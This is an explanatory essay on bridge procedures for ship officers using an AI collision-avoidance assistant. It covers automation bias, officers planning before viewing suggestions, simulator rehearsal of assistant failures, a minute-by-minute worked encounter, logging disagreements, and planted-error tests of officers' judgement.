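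Procedures have to make the assistant's advice easy to check. In five experiments with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An officer who has to cross the bridge to take a bearing will probably take fewer bearings.

The company can also require officers to say aloud why they accept or reject a suggestion. The reason should describe the traffic, for example "Her bearing is steady, she's on my starboard side, and it's clear to starboard", and "The assistant recommends it" should not count. Officers have to look at the traffic to give such a reason, and the lookout can object if any of it is wrong. This takes a few seconds. In medicine, forcing functions include asking people to rule out an alternative explicitly, but it is a guess that spoken reasons would help on a bridge.

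An officer who disagrees with the assistant can call the master for a second judgement, but the master can't settle every difference. In the Swedish trial, 15 of 55 navigators' plans did not match AIM's first suggestion. If three officers each met ten ships a day and disagreed with the assistant that often, the master would get about eight calls a day, some of them at night. It would be more practical for officers to call when an independent check leaves any doubt, or when the ship will pass within the distance set in the standing orders.

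A clear order with a fixed trigger also makes it easier to call the master, because the officer doesn't have to decide whether a doubt is serious enough to wake them. Christie (2026), in *Maritime Training*, gives the invented example of an officer who sees the ship drifting towards the edge of her planned track but hesitates to speak because the master is busy with the pilot. Christie's organisation has supported bridge teamwork training for more than 300 deck officers, and he argues that agreeing with the principles in a classroom is a poor guide to what people do under pressure.

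### Watches without suggestions

Officers who stand a watch without the assistant have to rely on their own judgement, and they find out whether they still can. Making a plan before seeing the assistant's suggestion tests their judgement less, because they may plan carelessly and wait for the assistant to correct them.

There is almost no evidence on how often officers would need such practice. The students in Manzey's study kept their diagnostic skill after two hours with an aid, but officers could use one for years. If one watch in ten is unassisted, an officer who manoeuvres once a day gets about 18 unaided manoeuvres in a six-month contract. Planning first in every encounter would give far more practice, so unassisted watches make more sense as an addition to it than as a replacement.

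The main drawback of practising with the assistant switched off is that it can't warn of a boat that everyone has missed. The company can avoid most of this risk, and comply more clearly with Rule 5, by switching off only the suggestions and leaving the detection alerts on. Clear days in open water are the best time for this practice.

### Rehearsing failures

A warning that the assistant can fail may have little effect until the officer has seen it happen. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the aid could fail. During training, one group also saw it miss two faults out of ten. When it first missed a fault in the later test, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it happen. The percentages imply only ten or eleven people per group, but the difference was statistically significant. The two groups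 did about equally well on the next missed fault, presumably because everyone had now seen a miss. A company would do better to give officers that experience in a simulator than to let them get it at sea.

The training did not help students reject wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students accepted it, with nearly equal proportions in both groups. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which students saw false diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

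Sauer and colleagues (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. Depending on their group, the automation was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. The groups had different levels of trust after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

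Neither Buçinca nor Sauer tested ships' officers, and the training studies used process-control tasks. These studies still give a company good reason to include two kinds of failure in simulator training: the assistant failing to detect a boat and the assistant making a bad suggestion. Officers who practise only with undetected boats could remain just as ready to accept a dangerous turn. How often they would need to repeat the training is unknown.

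Tsipursky (2026), in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposes a simpler exercise that needs no working assistant. The instructor gives a trainee a reassuring automated summary of the traffic, then a conflicting observation from a separate source. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding which advice deserves confidence. The instructor looks at four questions:

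- Can the trainee state exactly what the summary means?
- Can they identify the observations that would confirm or contradict it?
- Can they name what remains unknown?
- Can the team explain when the matter has to go to the officer or master with authority to decide?

With AIM's trial settings, the summary "no dangerous targets" means only that no tracked ship is predicted to pass within half a mile in the next 24 minutes. Two compass bearings could show that it is wrong to take this as reassurance. The trainee doesn't know how accurate the predicted CPA is or what the other ship will do, and the standing orders may require a call at one mile.

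This proposal comes from an opinion article and has no trial results. It would teach officers to reason about a summary as well as find it on a screen. But the instructor supplies the contradiction, so the trainee doesn't practise noticing one. If the summary is always wrong, trainees may also learn to reject every summary. An instructor could prevent this by sometimes making the conflicting observation the wrong one.

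### The silent assistant, minute by minute

The model procedure below combines several of these measures. It uses the earlier encounter, in which the officer's ship steers north at 15 knots and another ship, 6 miles away on a bearing of 050°, steers west at the same speed. The predicted CPA is 0.52 miles, so an assistant with a half-mile limit gives no alert. The master's orders require the officer to call the master if a ship will pass within a mile.

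| Minute | Range and bearing | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 miles, 050° | Sees the ship and takes a compass bearing. Expects a change of about 4° in three minutes if she will pass 2 miles clear |
| 1 | 5.6 miles, 050° | Makes a plan: if the bearing hardly changes, turn to starboard and pass astern. Checks by eye and radar that there is room |
| 3 | 4.9 miles, 051° | Takes another bearing, finds a change of only 1° and treats the encounter as a collision risk |
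| 4 | 4.6 miles, 052° | Opens the assistant's screen, which shows a CPA of 0.52 miles and no alert. Calls the master |
| 5 | 4.2 miles, 052° | Tells the lookout the reason and turns 60° to starboard |
| 8 | 3.0 miles, 041° | Sees the bearing moving quickly to the left, so the turn is working |
| 13 | 1.7 miles, 346° | Sees that the other ship is at her closest, and starts to come back gradually once she is past and clear |
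| After the encounter | | Logs that the assistant gave no alert for a ship that required action |

Before opening the assistant's screen, the officer decides that there is a risk of collision. The lack of an alarm is then no reason to change the plan, because the predicted closest point of approach (CPA) is outside the alarm limit by much less than the possible error. The screen is still useful because it might show another vessel in the path of the turn.

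Spending five minutes on checks reduces the distance at which the ships pass. If the ships turned instantly, a 60-degree turn would give a CPA of 2.5 miles at the start but 1.65 miles after five minutes. A 30-degree turn would give 1.04 miles at the start but 0.58 miles after five minutes. The officer therefore needs to plan a larger turn to allow for the time spent checking.

### When the officer is wrong

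Now suppose the other ship starts on a bearing of 045°, with everything else the same. The ships are on course to collide in 17 minutes. The assistant sounds an alert at once. The officer acknowledges it, leaves the suggested manoeuvre hidden and takes a bearing, but misreads it as 041°.

Three minutes later the officer correctly reads 045°. The bearing seems to have changed by 4 degrees, so the officer concludes that the ship will pass nearly 2 miles astern and plans to hold course. The officer then opens the assistant's suggestion, which gives a predicted CPA of zero and recommends a turn to starboard.

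The procedure needs a rule for when the officer and the assistant disagree about whether there is a risk of collision. A sensible one is that the officer treats the risk as real until an independent check settles the matter. This follows from Rule 7 of the collision regulations, under which doubt counts as risk. It also prevents an officer from using a mistaken plan to dismiss a correct alert.

The officer prepares to turn and takes a third bearing at minute 5. If the first two had been right, it would be about 048°. It is still 045°, and the radar bearing matches. The officer turns 60 degrees to starboard, and the ships pass 2.1 miles apart. Accepting the suggestion immediately would have given a wider clearance of 3 miles, but an officer who simply trusted their own judgement would have carried on towards a collision.

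This rule helps less when the officer and the assistant both detect a risk but the assistant suggests a different turn from the one the officer would make, or when the cautious turn leads towards a third ship. The officer then has to choose an action that complies with the COLREGs, and slowing down may give more time to decide. If still unsure, the officer calls the master but takes any urgent action without waiting.

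### What the procedure costs

In dense traffic, an officer can take bearings of six ships within a few minutes, but can't make and explain six plans while keeping a lookout. The full procedure is therefore realistic only for the one or two ships that may require a manoeuvre. In a busy strait, the company should put a second officer on the bridge or let suggestions appear immediately when the TCPA is short. Showing suggestions immediately weakens the procedure where bad advice may be most likely, but it would be worse to have an officer reading a form during a close encounter.

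Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing measures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The assistant's confidence may be a poor way to predict which cases those are, since the confidence scores in the Caskade experiment varied much less than the aid's real reliability. A company could use simpler triggers, such as a new kind of water, a recent software update or poor visibility, as long as there is time.

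Officers may also start to treat the checks as a formality. If the assistant required a plan for every ship, an officer who meets ten ships a day would have to enter 1,800 plans over a contract, although only about 180 encounters would need a manoeuvre. After a few weeks, many officers would probably type whatever unlocked the screen. Requiring a plan only when a manoeuvre may be necessary would remove most of this work. Managers could look for identical plans in very different encounters, but they should first ask whether the form is too long.

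Delaying good advice is a more serious objection, because a good assistant gives far more good advice than bad. In the worked encounter, each minute of delay before a 60-degree turn reduces the CPA by about 0.18 miles. That loss is acceptable with 17 minutes left but may not be with five.

In Buçinca's experiment, forcing produced 19 more correct choices per 100 when the advice was wrong and, by the estimate above, 5 fewer when it was right. At those rates, forcing increases the total number of correct choices only if the AI is right less than roughly 79% of the time. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, forcing is worthwhile only if a mistake on bad advice is at least about 13 times as harmful as a mistake on good advice.

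That ratio is plausible at sea, where rejecting a good turn usually does far less harm than accepting a dangerous one. But nobody knows whether these effects apply to officers, and the calculation leaves out the value of practice. The case for the procedure is good in open water when officers have time to spare, but much weaker in a crowded strait.

### Logging disagreements

An officer is unlikely to notice a small change in the assistant's performance. Suppose an update raises the share of poor suggestions from 2% to 4%. An officer who meets ten ships a day would see about six poor suggestions in a fortnight instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. In a fleet that meets 3,000 ships a day, poor suggestions would rise from 60 a day to 120, and a manager ashore could notice within days.

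The log needs only the officer's plan, the assistant's suggestion, the action taken and the reason. Someone who knows the COLREGs should review a sample and judge both the plan and the suggestion, since both may be poor. The sample should include some cases in which the officer and the assistant agreed, because a log of disagreements would miss any mistake they shared.

Officers won't report their own mistakes if they expect to be criticised for them. The misread bearing in the example above is one of the most useful entries a company could get, because the assistant prevented an accident, but it is also the easiest for the officer to leave out. Reviewers should therefore use the log to change settings, training and software, and keep it out of performance reviews. This takes some managers' time and removes a possible way to identify weak officers.

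### Testing whether judgement is still active

A company can plant errors in the assistant's advice during simulator sessions to find out whether officers still judge that advice for themselves. It should never do this at sea, where an officer might act on the false advice.

Medical researchers have used this method. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, clinicians reviewed simulated patients with sepsis and received some unsafe recommendations, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. The researchers set out to measure whether clinicians rejected the advice or asked for senior help, and whether another person could talk them out of their first decision. They also looked at how much the advice changed the doses and where the clinicians looked.

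A bridge simulator could provide similar measures:

| Measure | Sign of active judgement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response to planted bad suggestions | The officer rejects them but accepts good ones | An officer who rejects everything also catches all the bad ones |
| Change from the officer's plan to the final manoeuvre | The officer moves towards good suggestions more than bad ones | A careless first plan may change a great deal |
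| First bearing or radar check of a ship | It comes before any alert | Officers may check more when they know someone is watching |
| Calls to the master | The officer calls when a check leaves doubt | Frequent calls may come from a lack of skill |

Most training sessions should contain no planted error, or officers will learn to expect one. Some should include a boat that the assistant misses, and others should include a correct alert that contradicts a misleading observation from the instructor. To measure how far advice changes an officer's plan, the instructor must record the plan before the officer sees the advice, as Jirak and colleagues did in their survey.

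The results are more useful for judging a fleet's procedures than an individual officer. If 100 officers each face two planted errors and accept 30% of the errors overall, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 percentage points. But an individual officer who accepts bad suggestions 30% of the time has a 49% chance of rejecting both and getting a perfect score.

The company should also test officers with the assistant switched off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* includes an experiment that looks for an AI's errors in people's later unaided work. A company could likewise look for the small turns that AIM often suggested in crossing encounters. If officers who have used such an assistant for a year make smaller turns unaided than similar officers who have not, they have probably picked up the habit from it, even if they can explain every turn they make.
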